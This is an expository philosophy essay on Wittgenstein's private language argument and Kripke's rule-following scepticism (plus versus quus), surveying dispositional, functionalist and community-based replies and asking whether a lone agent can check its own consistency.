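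Other defenders deny that Wittgenstein relied on the principle at all. In *Wittgenstein on Verification and Private Languages*, Clegg (2020) complains that commentators have made Wittgenstein look like a verificationist "without question". Wittgenstein's lectures of 1946–47 give Clegg some support. In them he discussed the biographer Lytton Strachey's description of what Queen Victoria thought as she lay dying. Nobody could have known her thoughts, but according to Peter Geach, whom Munz quotes, Wittgenstein expressly rejected the view that the description was therefore meaningless. He held that it had meaning through its connection with the wider practice of describing people's thoughts, just as a chess move sketched on a scrap of paper has meaning because people play chess.

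The evidence is mixed, though. In another student's notes, which Munz also quotes, Wittgenstein asks of Strachey, "If he could not conceivably know, what sense could this have?" In a third set, he allows that we may say Strachey was guessing, but adds that this is a different use of "guess" from the one we learned. A fair reading is that he thought the possibility of finding out whether a sentence is true affects how we use it, but isn't required for every sentence to make sense. If so, the prisoner's uncheckable mark is meaningful because it belongs to a wider practice that "S" lacks, in which people often record what they see and often check such records.

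Kenny's answer to Thomson was brief. In a footnote that Coelho quotes, he agrees with her that the *Investigations* doesn't contain the argument she states. He traces the argument he does find there to the idea, from Wittgenstein's early picture theory, that a proposition must be capable of being false. This requirement is weaker than verificationism, because a statement can be false without anyone being able to find out. But Coelho reasonably complains that Kenny doesn't explain what was wrong with Thomson's version.

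Coelho replies to her that the diarist never fixed what "S" applies to, so the question of finding out whether something is S doesn't arise. This is a good answer to the charge of verificationism, but it doesn't use the second premise and is no longer an argument from the lack of a check.

### Where do checks stop?

Ayer had raised a different objection in the 1954 symposium, asking why public checks were supposed to be better than private ones. A traveller who looks up a departure time in a printed timetable has to recognise the figures on the page. If he isn't sure whether a figure is a 3 or an 8, he can ask another passenger, but then he has to recognise what she says. He can't finish checking unless he simply recognises something at some point. Ayer asked why the diarist may not simply recognise a sensation if the traveller may simply recognise a printed figure.

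Garrett argues that even in a language like English, where other speakers can correct us, our agreement with them ultimately rests on each person's memory and on how things appear to each of us. He adds that for some ordinary statements, such as "I have a headache", there seems to be no gap between seeming right and being right. One can reply that we also apply the word "headache" to other people and can be wrong about them, but Garrett says it is unclear how that helps with the first-person case.

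Ayer's argument defeats any principle on which a recognition counts only after someone has checked it. Such a principle would require a check of the check, and so on without end, so nobody would ever have followed a rule. The argument doesn't so easily defeat Holborow's principle, which requires only that a check be possible. The traveller who reads "8.15" and walks to the platform hasn't tested his eyesight, but he could have put on his glasses. He can test any recognition he relies on, though not all of them at once, whereas the diarist can't test his recognition of S at all. Ayer may still ask why the possibility of a test matters if the traveller's reading is good without one. This objection is close to Law's complaint about gerrymandering, and the best answer is again that there was a figure on the page for the traveller to misread, whereas we don't yet know what it would be to misrecognise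 S.

Rhees gave an answer of this kind in his reply to Ayer, holding that sameness comes from language and that we need language to recognise something as the same. Coelho reports C. W. K. Mundle's objection that this is backwards, since surely we first notice that two things are alike and then give them the same name. Mundle has a point, because a dog can tell its owner's footsteps from a stranger's without language. But, as with "tove", noticing a likeness doesn't settle which likeness a name is for. Holborow takes Rhees's real point to be that language lets us pick out the aspect of a thing that interests us.

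According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objections like Ayer's miss the private language argument because, on the encyclopedia's reading, it doesn't depend on distrust of memory. But Grandy (1976), in *The Private Language Argument*, argued that the argument, as both Thomson and Kenny interpret it, applies to public languages as much as to private ones. His objection is understandable for Kenny's version, since speakers of English also have to remember what their words mean.

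Whoever is right about Wittgenstein, Ayer's point means that no outside check can replace all of an agent's own judgment. An examiner who asks a colleague to mark the same script must still read the colleague's mark and judge whether it differs from her own. She gains an answer that may go against her, but she has to trust herself to notice when it does.

### Rules as abilities

David Pears defends the principle by comparing language with marksmanship. Law quotes his example of a rifle range where you glimpse the target down the sight before you fire and never see it again, and nobody else sees it at all. Pears says there would be no point in pulling the trigger. You couldn't learn to shoot well there, or even try to, because you would have no way to know whether you had succeeded. He contrasts this with blinking in bright light, which needs no test of success because nobody does it intentionally.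 He is claiming that nothing you did on such a range would count as exercising a skill, which is stronger than saying the skill would be hard to acquire there.

Law replies that the prisoner acquires his skill immediately, without any target practice. He decides what the exclamation mark will stand for and uses it correctly from then on. Pears could answer, as Law recognises, that the prisoner already had a general skill of introducing signs. This seems right, since the prisoner had presumably spent years among people who corrected him. But even if he needed checks to acquire the skill, it doesn't follow that he needs one each time he uses it. A marksman who learned on an ordinary range doesn't lose his aim when someone covers the target, though we might trust it less after a year.

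Law proposes instead that following a rule requires only a reliable ability to apply a sign as one originally intended. The follower needs no way to check that this ability is reliable. This explains why the prisoner seems to be following a rule, and it fits Ayer's observation that every check ends in a recognition that nobody has checked. The "No Check, No Rule" argument conflates keeping to a rule with being able to show that one has kept to it, and Law's account distinguishes them.

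Suppose two prisoners in neighbouring cells each start a diary in January, marking the days on which they see a rat. In March one of them has a fever, and afterwards he marks the days without a rat and doesn't notice the change. In June each looks through his diary to see whether he is still using the mark as he did in January. Each finds about half the pages marked and feels sure that he is. On the ability account, the prisoner who had the fever has stopped following his rule and the other is still following his, but the account gives neither of them a way to tell which one he is.

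An agent that can't verify its own consistency may still be perfectly consistent, and its inability to check is no evidence that it has drifted. It may even be right whenever it says "I am going on as before", but saying so doesn't confirm anything if it would have said the same after a change. Someone who knew that the first prisoner was reliable could learn from his word what the mark meant, but would need evidence of his reliability from another source.

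The account also relies heavily on the words "original intention". An ability is an ability to get something right, and here the prisoner's intention has to determine what counts as right. His decision in January to record the days on which he saw a rat seems to do this, since he already knew the word "rat", but that single decision has to cover every day for the rest of his sentence, including days he never thought about. If he finds a dead rat under his bunk in July, on this account he must do what he originally intended, and it is not obvious what about him in January determined what that was.

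## Is there any fact about an agent that settles which rule it has been following?

The prisoner's rule may simply have been vague about unusual cases like a dead rat. Kripke's sceptic raises the same problem for addition, which doesn't seem vague at all. He asks what fact about a person who has been adding numbers for years makes addition the rule she has been following.

### Plus and quus

Suppose a schoolgirl has only ever added numbers below 57. Her teacher asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. The sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. He agrees that 125 is the sum of the two numbers, but suggests that she has never used "+" for sums. Perhaps she has used it for a function that Kripke calls quaddition, or "quus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives this definition:

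x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Plus and quus give the same answer to all 3,249 sums of the form x + y in which both numbers are between 0 and 56. So even if the girl had done all of them correctly, her exercise book would fit quus as well as it fits plus. Larger sums could rule out quus, but there will always be a largest number that she has added, and the sceptic can define another function that departs from addition just beyond it.

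Kripke calls the suggestion wild and has no doubt that it is false. But he argues that if it is false, some fact about the girl's past use of "+" must make it so, and he asks which fact that is.

The girl can't answer the sceptic by doing the sum again. The Internet Encyclopedia distinguishes two senses in which "125" can be correct. It is correct in arithmetic, because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. It is also the correct answer to the question as the girl understands it, provided she means plus by "+". Recalculating confirms only that it is correct in the first sense, which the sceptic never doubted.

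She also can't answer the sceptic by inspecting herself more carefully. He grants her a perfect memory and full access to her own mind, so she can recall every sum she has done and what she was thinking at the time. He claims that she would still find nothing that settles whether she was following plus or quus.

The skeptic asks about the past because he and the girl need a shared language to argue in. If he began by doubting what she means by "plus" today, he couldn't state his challenge. But once he has shown that nothing settled what she meant yesterday, the same argument applies to today.

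The same challenge applies to words for ordinary objects. *Rule-Following II* (Reiland, 2024) repeats Kripke's example of a "tabair", which is a chair at the base of the Eiffel Tower or a table anywhere else. If a man has never been to Paris, his past uses of "table" fit tabairs just as well as tables. Even if the prisoner remembered perfectly that he resolved to mark the days on which he saw a rat, the sceptic would still ask what made "rat" cover some animals and not others.

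Kripke asks for a fact that makes it true that the girl meant plus and not quus. He adds that this fact must show why she is justified in answering 125, because otherwise her answer would be arbitrary, even though it pleased her teacher.

### Instructions, feelings and simplicity

The girl may protest that she learned a general method rather than a list of examples. To add 57 to 68, she starts at 68 and counts on 57 more. The sceptic can ask what she meant by "count on". She has never counted on by as many as 57 steps in her sums so far, so her rule may have been to count on in the usual way for up to 56 steps and otherwise to say "5". If she explains "count on" by another rule, he will ask what she meant by the words of that rule. Even if the instruction were engraved on her mind as on a slate, an idea Kripke considers, she would still have to interpret it.

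She might look instead for a distinctive experience of meaning plus. Kripke doubts that introspection reveals one, and argues that such an experience "would not tell me what to do in new cases" anyway (quoted in Reiland). Suppose a tingle has accompanied every "+" in the girl's exercise book. It may return when she reads "68 + 57", but it won't show her whether to answer 125 or 5. A mental picture of two heaps of marbles pushed together doesn't help either, because she has to decide how it applies to heaps of 57 or more. Wittgenstein's diarist also hoped that an inner experience would settle what counted as the same again. Unlike him, the girl has a public sign and a teacher, but the experience still doesn't settle which rule she is following.

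Kripke also considers the proposal that she grasps something abstract that already covers every pair of numbers, such as the sense that the philosopher Gottlob Frege would assign to "+". He objects that her grasp of this sense would still be a finite state of her mind, and the sceptic will ask what makes that state a grasp of addition.

Kripke argues that we can't answer the sceptic by pointing out that addition is simpler than quaddition. Scientists often prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit their data, but simplicity can only help us choose between hypotheses about some fact, and the sceptic denies that there is any such fact. The girl's knowledge of what she means also doesn't seem to depend on choosing between hypotheses. If she had to infer what she means from the best explanation of her own exercise book, she would know it no better than a stranger reading the book.

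David Lewis developed a different version of this idea. He thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that quaddition is "worse by a disjunction" than addition. On his view, when everything about the girl's use of "+" fits both, she means addition because it is more natural. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, compares the way a few sums could pick out an infinite function to the way a feeble tap on a small part of a crystal's surface can split the whole crystal along one of its natural planes. Burgess himself responds to the idea with what he calls an incredulous stare. Boghossian objects that he can see no notion of naturalness that would cover both the properties studied by science and the functions studied by mathematics.

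If Lewis is right, a lone agent regains a standard that applies to cases it hasn't answered yet, and that it can violate without noticing, but it gains no new way to check whether it is meeting that standard. The girl would have to rely on her own sense of which continuation is more natural, and Wittgenstein's pupil found it natural to write 1004 after 1000.

### What the girl would have said

Most of the debate has been about dispositions. The girl had never added 68 and 57, but she would have said 125 if asked, just as a glass that has never been dropped would break if it were. On the simplest dispositional account, to mean plus by "+" is to be disposed to answer with the sum. This account rules out the original version of quus, since she is not disposed to say 5.

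Kripke's first objection is that the girl's dispositions are finite. Someone reading out one digit a second for eighty years would get through about two and a half billion digits, so the girl would die before she heard the end of a question about two ten-billion-digit numbers. She therefore isn't disposed to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus to agree with plus for every pair of numbers she could manage and give 5 for the rest. Her dispositions fit the new quus as well as they fit plus.

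Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions are infinite in the same way. A glass is disposed to break at any number of places and times, even on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before we got it there. Blackburn thinks the girl is likewise disposed to give the sum of two enormous numbers, because she would reach it by repeating the procedures she already uses.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that using a procedure is already following a rule, so Blackburn assumes what he needs to explain. It also reports Boghossian's answer that we can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri without changing it, but to imagine the girl adding such numbers we may have to give her a brain the size of the universe. She would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with a brain like that, but we don't conclude from this that she has the potential to be world champion.

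Boghossian seems right that her dispositions don't cover every sum. But the functions they fail to rule out differ from addition only on sums she could never calculate, so this limit might not matter much to an agent that wanted to know whether it had been adding consistently. The second objection is more serious for such an agent.

A boy who never carries when he adds gets 28 for 19 + 19. He adds 9 and 9 to get 18, writes down the 8 and forgets the 1, then adds 1 and 1 to get 2. By the same method he gets 32 for 27 + 15. We want to say that he means addition and keeps making a mistake, but if by "+" he means whatever function he is disposed to compute, then he means addition without carrying, and 28 is right.

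So the simple dispositional account gives the boy a rule only by making it impossible for him to break it systematically. It would treat drift the same way. An examiner who had become more lenient by June would be correctly applying the rule she follows in June and would have no mistake to discover, because, as in the diarist's case, whatever she was steadily inclined to call right would be right.

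But the boy is also disposed to get 38 if he counts out nineteen marbles and then nineteen more, and he might then cross out his 28. Henry Jackman argues that a holistic account, which considers all of a person's dispositions together, survives Kripke's objections. He thinks those objections work only against accounts that tie the meaning of a word to a single disposition. If Jackman is right, a lone agent could catch some of its own mistakes by comparing one of its methods with another.

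But we still need a reason to count the marbles as the correction and the written sum as the error. Reiland describes Andrea Guardo's general version of this problem. On dispositional accounts, some of a person's dispositions determine what they mean, while those we would intuitively call dispositions to make mistakes are set aside. Guardo asks what justifies this choice. The boy may well treat the marbles as decisive, but that is another disposition, and he could have had the opposite one.

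According to Guardo's *Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions*, the most popular objection to Kripke's argument from finitude and mistake is that it considers only the most naive dispositional accounts. Jared Warren's less naive account counts only what a person would stably answer in the great majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing, such as drunkenness or exhaustion, interferes with her thinking. Her answer is stable if she keeps giving it when she checks and rechecks. This account deals well with careless slips, and of all these accounts it relies most on an agent's checks on itself.

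The boy who never carries is a harder case, because he may be sober and well rested and still get 28 every time he rechecks. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes someone who means a function like quus by "+" but regularly answers with the sum, and so regularly gets it wrong. Warren has to describe normal situations in a way that excludes her, and it is hard to see how he could do so without saying that in a normal situation she means addition. The right dispositions might constitute meaning addition even if we can't deduce the meaning from a description of them, but Warren still needs to say which dispositions they are.

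Kripke's third objection is that the relation between what someone means and what she later does is "normative, not descriptive". If the girl is tired, she may be disposed to answer 115 to 68 + 57. We can predict that answer from her dispositions, but if she means addition, she *should* say 125.

Many philosophers deny that meaning anything by a word puts us under an obligation. Kripke may not have needed a claim that strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* reports that he said in a 2021 seminar that he had meant "should" only conditionally. If the girl wants to keep to what she meant before, she should say 125. This weaker claim still matters to an agent checking its own consistency, because such an agent wants to keep to its earlier meaning.

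Reiland thinks the objection succeeds for language use, which people do intentionally and for reasons. A disposition makes the girl say 125 but doesn't guide her or give her a reason, from her own point of view, to say it. He adds that most of the recent dispositional accounts are meant to explain something more basic, which is how a mind represents tables or numbers. Since representing a table need not be an intentional act, nothing has to guide it. Such an account might succeed and still leave Kripke's original question about the girl unanswered.

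### Machines that break down

Perhaps the missing fact is that the girl's brain works like a calculator, which shows 125 for 68 + 57. We could then say that she means addition because her brain runs a program for adding. This is a simple version of functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do rather than what they are made of, much as one program can run on different computers. Kripke attacked functionalism briefly in a footnote to his book and at greater length in lectures in 1984. Burgess works from a transcript of one of these lectures, in which Kripke was speaking for himself and not for Wittgenstein.

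Kripke begins with the fact that real machines are finite. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can add numbers of any length if it receives them digit by digit from the right, because it only has to store whether to carry a 1. It can't multiply numbers of any length, because the intermediate results it has to store grow with the numbers. Multiplying any two numbers would therefore require unlimited memory, which no physical object has. So when we say that a machine multiplies, we can't mean that it gives the product of any two numbers.

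Burgess illustrates the problem with "nultiplication", a function that gives the product of two numbers if both are smaller than N, and zero otherwise, where N is some power of ten. If N is large enough, no machine will ever receive an input on which multiplication and nultiplication differ. We can then ask what makes a machine a multiplier and not a nultiplier.

Real machines also overheat and wear out, so the answers they give don't match multiplication perfectly either. Kripke argues that a machine malfunctions when it doesn't do what it is supposed to do, so we can't call its behaviour a malfunction until we have said which program it is supposed to be running. This is his response to the natural suggestion that a multiplier is a machine that would give the product if it never malfunctioned, and Burgess regards it as the crucial point of the lecture.

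Suppose we find a calculator on a beach, and it shows 5 whenever we enter a number greater than 56. It may be a faulty adding machine or a working quadding machine. If we open it, we may find a wire that produces the 5, but we can't tell from the wire whether it came loose or somebody put it there on purpose. With an ordinary calculator, we can ask the manufacturer. Kripke's example was a machine that fell from the sky, with no designer whose intentions could settle the matter. Our brains are in much the same position. Burgess remarks that even if a god designed them, we would also need the god to tell us what they were for.

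Stabler defended functionalism against this argument in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987). He argued that, with only "a very minor and natural elaboration", the usual definition of physical computation can escape Kripke's objections without being circular. Such an account could plausibly succeed, since a manufacturer can list the physical conditions under which a calculator works, such as temperatures and voltages, without mentioning addition.

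Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, defends Kripke by arguing that any attempt to determine which function a machine computes is circular. We don't know the function until we idealise the machine's behaviour by setting its breakdowns aside, and we can't tell which events are breakdowns until we know the function. If a calculator shows 125 at twenty degrees and 5 at sixty, a manufacturer will put sixty degrees outside the working range because he wanted an adding machine. Someone who took the calculator to compute another function could regard its behaviour at sixty degrees as normal. In a later paper, *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* (2018), Buechner extends the problem from minds to computers and suggests that we may never know what computers are.

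This seems too pessimistic about computers, because they have designers and users, but about right for an agent that hopes to settle its own rule by consulting a machine. If the girl builds an adding machine and it shows 5, she will say it is broken because she meant it to add. But the sceptic is asking whether she meant addition. The machine can show her that she has miscalculated, as long as something else has settled what she was trying to calculate.

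### Meaning as a basic fact

Kripke calls a reply to the sceptic "straight" if it names the fact the sceptic says is missing. The solution Kripke develops on Wittgenstein's behalf is not straight, since it accepts that there is no such fact and appeals to the practice of a community. The simplest straight reply is that the girl meant addition, and that this is a fact about her which we can't explain in other terms. Kripke called this reply desperate. He thought it left the nature of this state, and her confidence that she is in it, completely mysterious. He also couldn't see how any finite state of her mind could rule out a quus-like interpretation.

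Several philosophers think Kripke too quickly dismissed the reply that facts about meaning are basic. Colin McGinn objected that the sceptic simply assumes these facts must reduce to facts of some other kind. We don't usually reject a fact because we can't state it in different words. Boghossian adds that Kripke needed to show that a basic fact of this sort would be inherently odd, and never did. Boghossian himself is sympathetic to the reply when it is applied to the contents of thoughts, but finds it implausible for the meanings of words.

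John McDowell thinks that the sceptic's question depends on a mistaken assumption, that the girl must interpret whatever is in her mind before it can require one answer and exclude another. If so, any interpretation would need interpreting in turn, and no answer could satisfy the sceptic. McDowell thinks that someone who understands "68 + 57" can see what it requires without first interpreting it. This is persuasive as a description of how we ordinarily add. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues in reply that we can drop the demand for interpretation and still ask what makes 125 correct and 5 incorrect.

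If McDowell is right, a lone agent may have a good standard, and a solitary adder who gets 28 for 19 + 19 has made a mistake. Whether she could have acquired the standard alone is a separate question, because McDowell also gives customs and training an important place in understanding. His reply isn't designed to help her find the mistake. A quadder who answered 5 would also feel that she simply understood the question.

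Crispin Wright asks how the girl could know such a basic fact so easily. She can say what she means by "+" immediately, without evidence, and is usually right. Yet what she means also has to fit what she would say and do in situations she has never considered. Most facts of this kind are hard to know about oneself. For example, a man who calls himself brave may learn in his first real emergency that he is not.

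Wright proposes that the girl's best judgement about what she means helps to determine what she means, which would explain her authority on the matter. He develops this idea for intentions and extends it to meaning. The proposal doesn't have to imply that whatever seems right to her is right. The boy who never carries can be authoritative when he judges that he means addition and still get 19 + 19 wrong, because it is a fact of arithmetic that the sum is 38.

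The proposal assumes that the boy's judgement is about addition, and the sceptic will ask what makes it so. The proposal also gives an agent too little to check its own consistency. If the boy's best judgement in January determined what he meant then, his judgement in June that he still means the same thing has no special authority over the earlier judgement. He could be right on each occasion about what he means and still fail to notice that it has changed.

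Wright and Boghossian have since come to doubt that basic facts about meaning explain how a rule guides anyone. Boghossian argues that to act on a rule, I have to infer what it requires in the case in front of me. But inferring is itself a way of following a rule, so each inference would require another, without end. Alexander Miller answers that a person with the right training applies a rule directly, without inference. This is close to McDowell's view, and it stops the regress. It also means that when someone asks the girl why she wrote 125, she will soon run out of reasons to give.

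### Ginsborg's primitive normativity

Hannah Ginsborg tries to find a position between reducing meaning to dispositions and treating facts about meaning as basic. On her view, the girl means addition by "+" only if she is disposed to give certain answers and takes each answer to be appropriate to what went before. Ginsborg calls this attitude primitive because the girl can have it without first grasping a rule. A child who has seen 2, 4, 6, 8 can feel that 10 ought to come next before she can state the rule or even knows that there is one. According to Reiland, this is how Ginsborg distinguishes people, who use language with understanding, from automata, which merely respond.

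The view appeals to those who think that dispositions leave out guidance, because the girl not only says 125 but also takes that answer to fit. Ginsborg thinks this gives the sceptic the fact he asked for, since the correct answers are the ones the girl is disposed to regard as appropriate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia questions whether finding certain answers appropriate settles which rule someone is following. Like any other pattern, the answers someone finds appropriate fit more than one function. If Ginsborg relies on dispositions to choose between these functions, the problems of finitude and error return. The boy who never carries when he adds presumably takes his answer of 28 to be appropriate, and Wittgenstein's pupil, told to keep adding 2, certainly thought it was appropriate to write 1004 after 1000.

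For a lone agent, Ginsborg's account would restore the difference between following a rule and merely behaving regularly. It would also let the agent reject some of its own answers, as when the girl looks back at a hurried 115 and finds that it doesn't fit. It is less clear how the account would help against drift. If her sense of what is appropriate had changed over the year, the new answers would seem fitting to her, and she might start crossing out the old ones.

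### Facts or knowledge?

Ginsborg also disputes the usual view that Kripke's sceptic is asking about facts and not about knowledge. On that view, he differs from a sceptic who doubts whether we can know anything about the past, and who appeals to the limits of our memory and evidence, because Kripke's sceptic has removed those limits. In *Leaps in the Dark* (2018) and a 2024 paper, Ginsborg argues that Kripke's sceptic is asking whether a person who answers 125 knows how to go on or is taking a leap in the dark. Miller, who co-wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia entry that takes the usual view, replied to her in 2024.

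Kripke's text gives some support to each side. The assumption of perfect memory and perfect access to one's own mind is hard to explain if the sceptic only wants to know how the girl can tell what she meant. But Kripke also requires the missing fact to justify her answer, and he repeatedly describes someone without such a justification as acting blindly. Warren Goldfarb read him as demanding a justification that the girl could recognise for herself. Martin Kusch takes the argument to be about facts, but thinks its dialogue form, in which the sceptic questions the person whose meaning is in doubt, is essential to it.

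If the challenge is about knowledge, an agent might have been following a definite rule and still be unable to justify its next step. A straight reply would then need to show how the agent knows what its rule requires, which Lewis's appeal to naturalness, for example, doesn't do. The challenge is usually read as asking whether any fact settles which rule the agent was following, and this is worse for the agent and for anyone who might want to help it. The sceptic already grants the girl all possible evidence about herself. A friend who knew everything about her would find the same sums in her exercise book and the same thoughts behind them, and couldn't say which function she had meant either. So if other people can help her, it isn't by discovering a fact about her that she had missed.

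## How do other people's checks supply a standard in Kripke's sceptical solution?

Kripke accepts, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that no fact about the girl makes it true that she meant addition. But he calls the conclusion that nobody means anything by any word "insane and intolerable", and anyone who stated it would have to use words. He therefore sets out a solution, which he does not endorse. In it, other people's answers to the same sums help to settle when anyone may say that she means addition or has made a mistake, but they don't reveal what she meant.

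### Hume on causation

Kripke took the term "sceptical solution" from David Hume's *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Hume argued that when one billiard ball hits another, we see one movement and then the other, but nothing that forces the second to follow the first. He still accepted talk of causes, but traced our idea of a necessary connection to the expectation we form after seeing many similar collisions. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, calls this kind of view projective, because it treats talk of causes as expressing an attitude towards the regularities we observe rather than describing a further fact behind them. He reads Kripke's Wittgenstein as taking a similar view of talk about meaning.

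Kripke draws another lesson from Hume. If Hume is right, we can't call one event the cause of another while considering only those two events, because we need similar events to compare them with. Kripke calls this the impossibility of private causation, and he thinks we likewise can't say that a person is following a rule while considering only her.

Like Hume, Kripke's Wittgenstein reverses a familiar explanation. He holds that we say people have all grasped addition because they agree about sums, not that they agree because they have all grasped it. He treats their agreement as a "brute fact". He can't explain it by saying that they all have the same rule in mind, since the sceptic would then ask what makes it that rule.

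### When may we say that Jones means addition?

On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein's early *Tractatus* explains a sentence's meaning by giving its truth conditions, the circumstances that would make it true. To explain "Jones means addition by '+'" this way, we would need the fact that the sceptic couldn't find. Kripke thinks that in the *Investigations* Wittgenstein asks instead for the sentence's assertability conditions, the circumstances in which we may assert it, and what use it is to us to assert it then.

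Miller (2020) points out in *What is the Sceptical Solution?* that the term can mislead, because philosophers often use it for evidence that a sentence is true. For example, wet paving stones entitle me to say that it has been raining, because rain makes them wet. Jones's answers can't support "Jones means addition" in this way if there is no further fact for them to be evidence of. On Miller's reading, they are simply the circumstances in which speakers are disposed to assert the sentence and regard one another as justified in asserting it.

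According to Kripke, Jones may say that he means addition whenever he feels confident that he can do new sums correctly. He may also call 125 the right answer to 68 + 57 just because he is inclined to give it. He doesn't need to consult his past or find a justification. But he is entitled to say these things only provisionally, because other people may correct him.

To say that Jones means addition, Smith has to compare Jones's answers with those he is inclined to give himself. He will expect them to agree almost every time on very easy sums, but on longer ones he can allow for slips if he can see Jones as trying to follow the usual procedure. The boy who never carries might pass this test, because when he gets 28 for 19 + 19, his teacher can see which step he leaves out and can expect him to accept the correction. If he answered 5 whenever either number was larger than 56, as a quadder would,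 and nobody could persuade him that this was wrong, she would stop saying that he meant addition.

Kripke doesn't say how often Jones and Smith have to agree. He is describing roughly when people accept that someone has learned to add. He isn't trying to define following a rule, since a definition would have to specify which facts make someone a rule-follower.

Barry Stroud objected that this description is too general. We might know that everyone in a community uses the word "otiose" in the same way without knowing that it means functionless. Similarly, if we know only that Jones uses "+" as everyone else does, we can't say whether he means plus or times. Miller replies that we should compare Jones's answers specifically with those the community gives when it is disposed to say "'+' means addition". For 68 and 57, the community then answers 125, whereas it would answer 3,876 if it were disposed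 to say "'+' means times".

On this reply, other people can also do more than sort Jones's answers into normal and abnormal ones. Miller thinks they could be entitled to say that Jones means quaddition if he answers as they would if they were disposed to say "'+' means quaddition". They could then tell him he had made a mistake in quaddition, although none of them quadds.

Kripke says that, for some rules, once other people have judged that Jones has mastered the rule, they may accept his sincere claim to be following it without testing him again. This gives a self-check some weight. For example, if an examiner has spent several years comparing her marks with her colleagues', they have reason to believe her when she says she marked a script in her usual way. On Kripke's account, though, she earned this trust by passing their earlier checks, and she could lose it if her marks began to look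 strange to them.

### Jones considered in isolation

Miller explains why the account needs other people by considering Jones alone. We may then say that 125 is the correct answer when Jones is confidently inclined to give it, but we may also say that 125 *seems* correct to him in exactly the same circumstances. So we could never say that an answer seemed right to Jones but was wrong. The same is true of the rule itself, because the confidence that entitles us to say that Jones means addition also entitles us to say that he seems to himself to mean it.

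Now suppose that Jones belongs to a community and answers 115. We may say that 115 seems right to him, since that depends on his inclination, but not that it is right, since that depends on what the others are confidently inclined to answer, which is 125. The others don't have to be present, as long as they would disagree with his answer and he regards it as open to correction.

But other people's inclinations aren't obviously better than Jones's own, so Kripke's account relies on how people treat a disagreement. If Smith merely said he was inclined to give a different answer, Jones might reply that people have different inclinations. But Jones has learned to treat another person's answer as a reason to check his own, and if he still can't see his mistake, others may stop trusting him with sums. So when he calls 125 correct, he is making a claim that he is prepared to withdraw.

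Simon Blackburn proposed treating a person at different times as something like a community. On that view, Jones might be able to correct himself in the morning. Miller sets this aside by stipulating that a community has at least two people who can interact at the same time. The stipulation fits Kripke's account, but it doesn't explain why tomorrow's Jones couldn't check today's Jones as Smith does. Kripke would presumably answer, as Esfeld does, that Jones's present inclination always prevails.

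Kripke's claim is about when we are entitled to call an answer correct. He explicitly rejects the theory that 125 is the correct answer *because* most people would give it. That theory would be a dispositional account of a whole community, and the sceptic could raise at least some of his earlier objections against it.

### The grocer

Assertability conditions are only half of the account, because a practice of saying things in certain circumstances could be useless. Kripke explains what talk of meaning is for by describing a customer who asks a grocer for five apples. She expects him to count as she does and not by some bizarre rule. If the bill involves adding 68 and 57, she may let him do the sum, because she expects his answer to agree with hers. He might make a mistake or try to cheat her, but she would know how to deal with either.

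She would be much less sure how to deal with a quadder. If he sold her apples for 68 pence and pears for 57, he would ask for 5 pence, sincerely thinking that "68 + 57" came to 5. Miller similarly warns about lending money to someone who means quaddition. If he borrowed £68 from you and then another £57, he might offer you £5 and consider the debt settled.

When people say that the grocer means addition, they let others know that they can rely on him. They have a reason to test children before trusting them with money and to correct their wrong sums. Kripke says that someone who is "an incorrigible deviant in enough respects" can't take part in the community's life or communicate with its members. But people who all gave quus-like answers could presumably trade with one another. Kripke says that they would share a different form of life, meaning the responses they agree in and how those responses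 fit into their activities.

The grocer example also shows why others must be able to observe what they check. The customer can count the apples in the bag. If the grocer had a private sign for a sensation that nobody else could identify, the customer couldn't compare his use of it with her own, and the claim that he meant something by it would serve no purpose for her. Kripke thus derives the impossibility of a private language from his account of rules in general, without a separate argument about sensations.

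### Taking Crusoe into our community

Kripke says his account doesn't imply that Crusoe stopped following rules when he was shipwrecked. In his view, anyone who describes Crusoe as a rule-follower is "taking him into our community" and judging him by the tests we use on one another. The account implies only that a person "considered in isolation (whether or not he is physically isolated)" can't be said to follow rules.

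Suppose Crusoe cuts a notch in a post every morning to count the days. We watch through a telescope as he oversleeps on Thursday and cuts no notch, then cuts one as usual on Friday. We can say that he is counting the days and has missed one, because we compare his notches with our own count. He doesn't have to know that we are there. We would be considering him in isolation if we described only his movements and his confidence that he was going on as before, without comparing them with how anyone else counts.

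Whether we consider a person in isolation depends on what we use to judge her, not on where she is. If we try to find out what rule an examiner follows solely from her thoughts and inclinations, we consider her in isolation even if she works in a busy office, because we leave out her colleagues just as we left ourselves out of the description of Crusoe. When she marks alone at home, we can still compare her marks with the ones her colleagues would give.

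This makes Kripke's position more moderate, but it also makes his claim about Crusoe less clear. Crusoe cuts his notches in the same way before and after we pick up the telescope. On Kripke's account, we become entitled to describe him as following a rule, but we don't give him one by watching him. Hume similarly thinks we become entitled to describe a collision as a case of causation when we compare it with others. Someone who thinks Crusoe was already counting the days will feel that we can describe him this way only because it was true before we came.

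Miller doubts that Kripke's remark covers a Crusoe who has been alone since birth. We might be able to say that he followed rules if we imagined him as a member of our community, but that doesn't show that he could follow rules as he is. Similarly, an orphan might have inherited a fortune if she were a duke's daughter, but that doesn't show how much money she has. Miller leaves the point open because he doesn't think the rest of his argument depends on it.

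Even on the generous reading, Crusoe doesn't gain a way to check himself. We can see through the telescope that he has missed Thursday, but he can't tell from his post that anything is wrong unless he finds some other sign that he overslept.

### Does the solution undermine itself?

Wright thinks the sceptical solution can't limit the sceptic's argument to claims about meaning. Whether a sentence is true depends on what it means and on how the world is. If there is no fact about what "Snow is white" means, it is hard to see how there could be a fact about whether it is true. Wright compares this to asking whether an exhibition is worth visiting, which depends partly on how well the exhibits are presented. If good presentation isn't entirely a matter of fact, neither is whether the exhibition is worth visiting.

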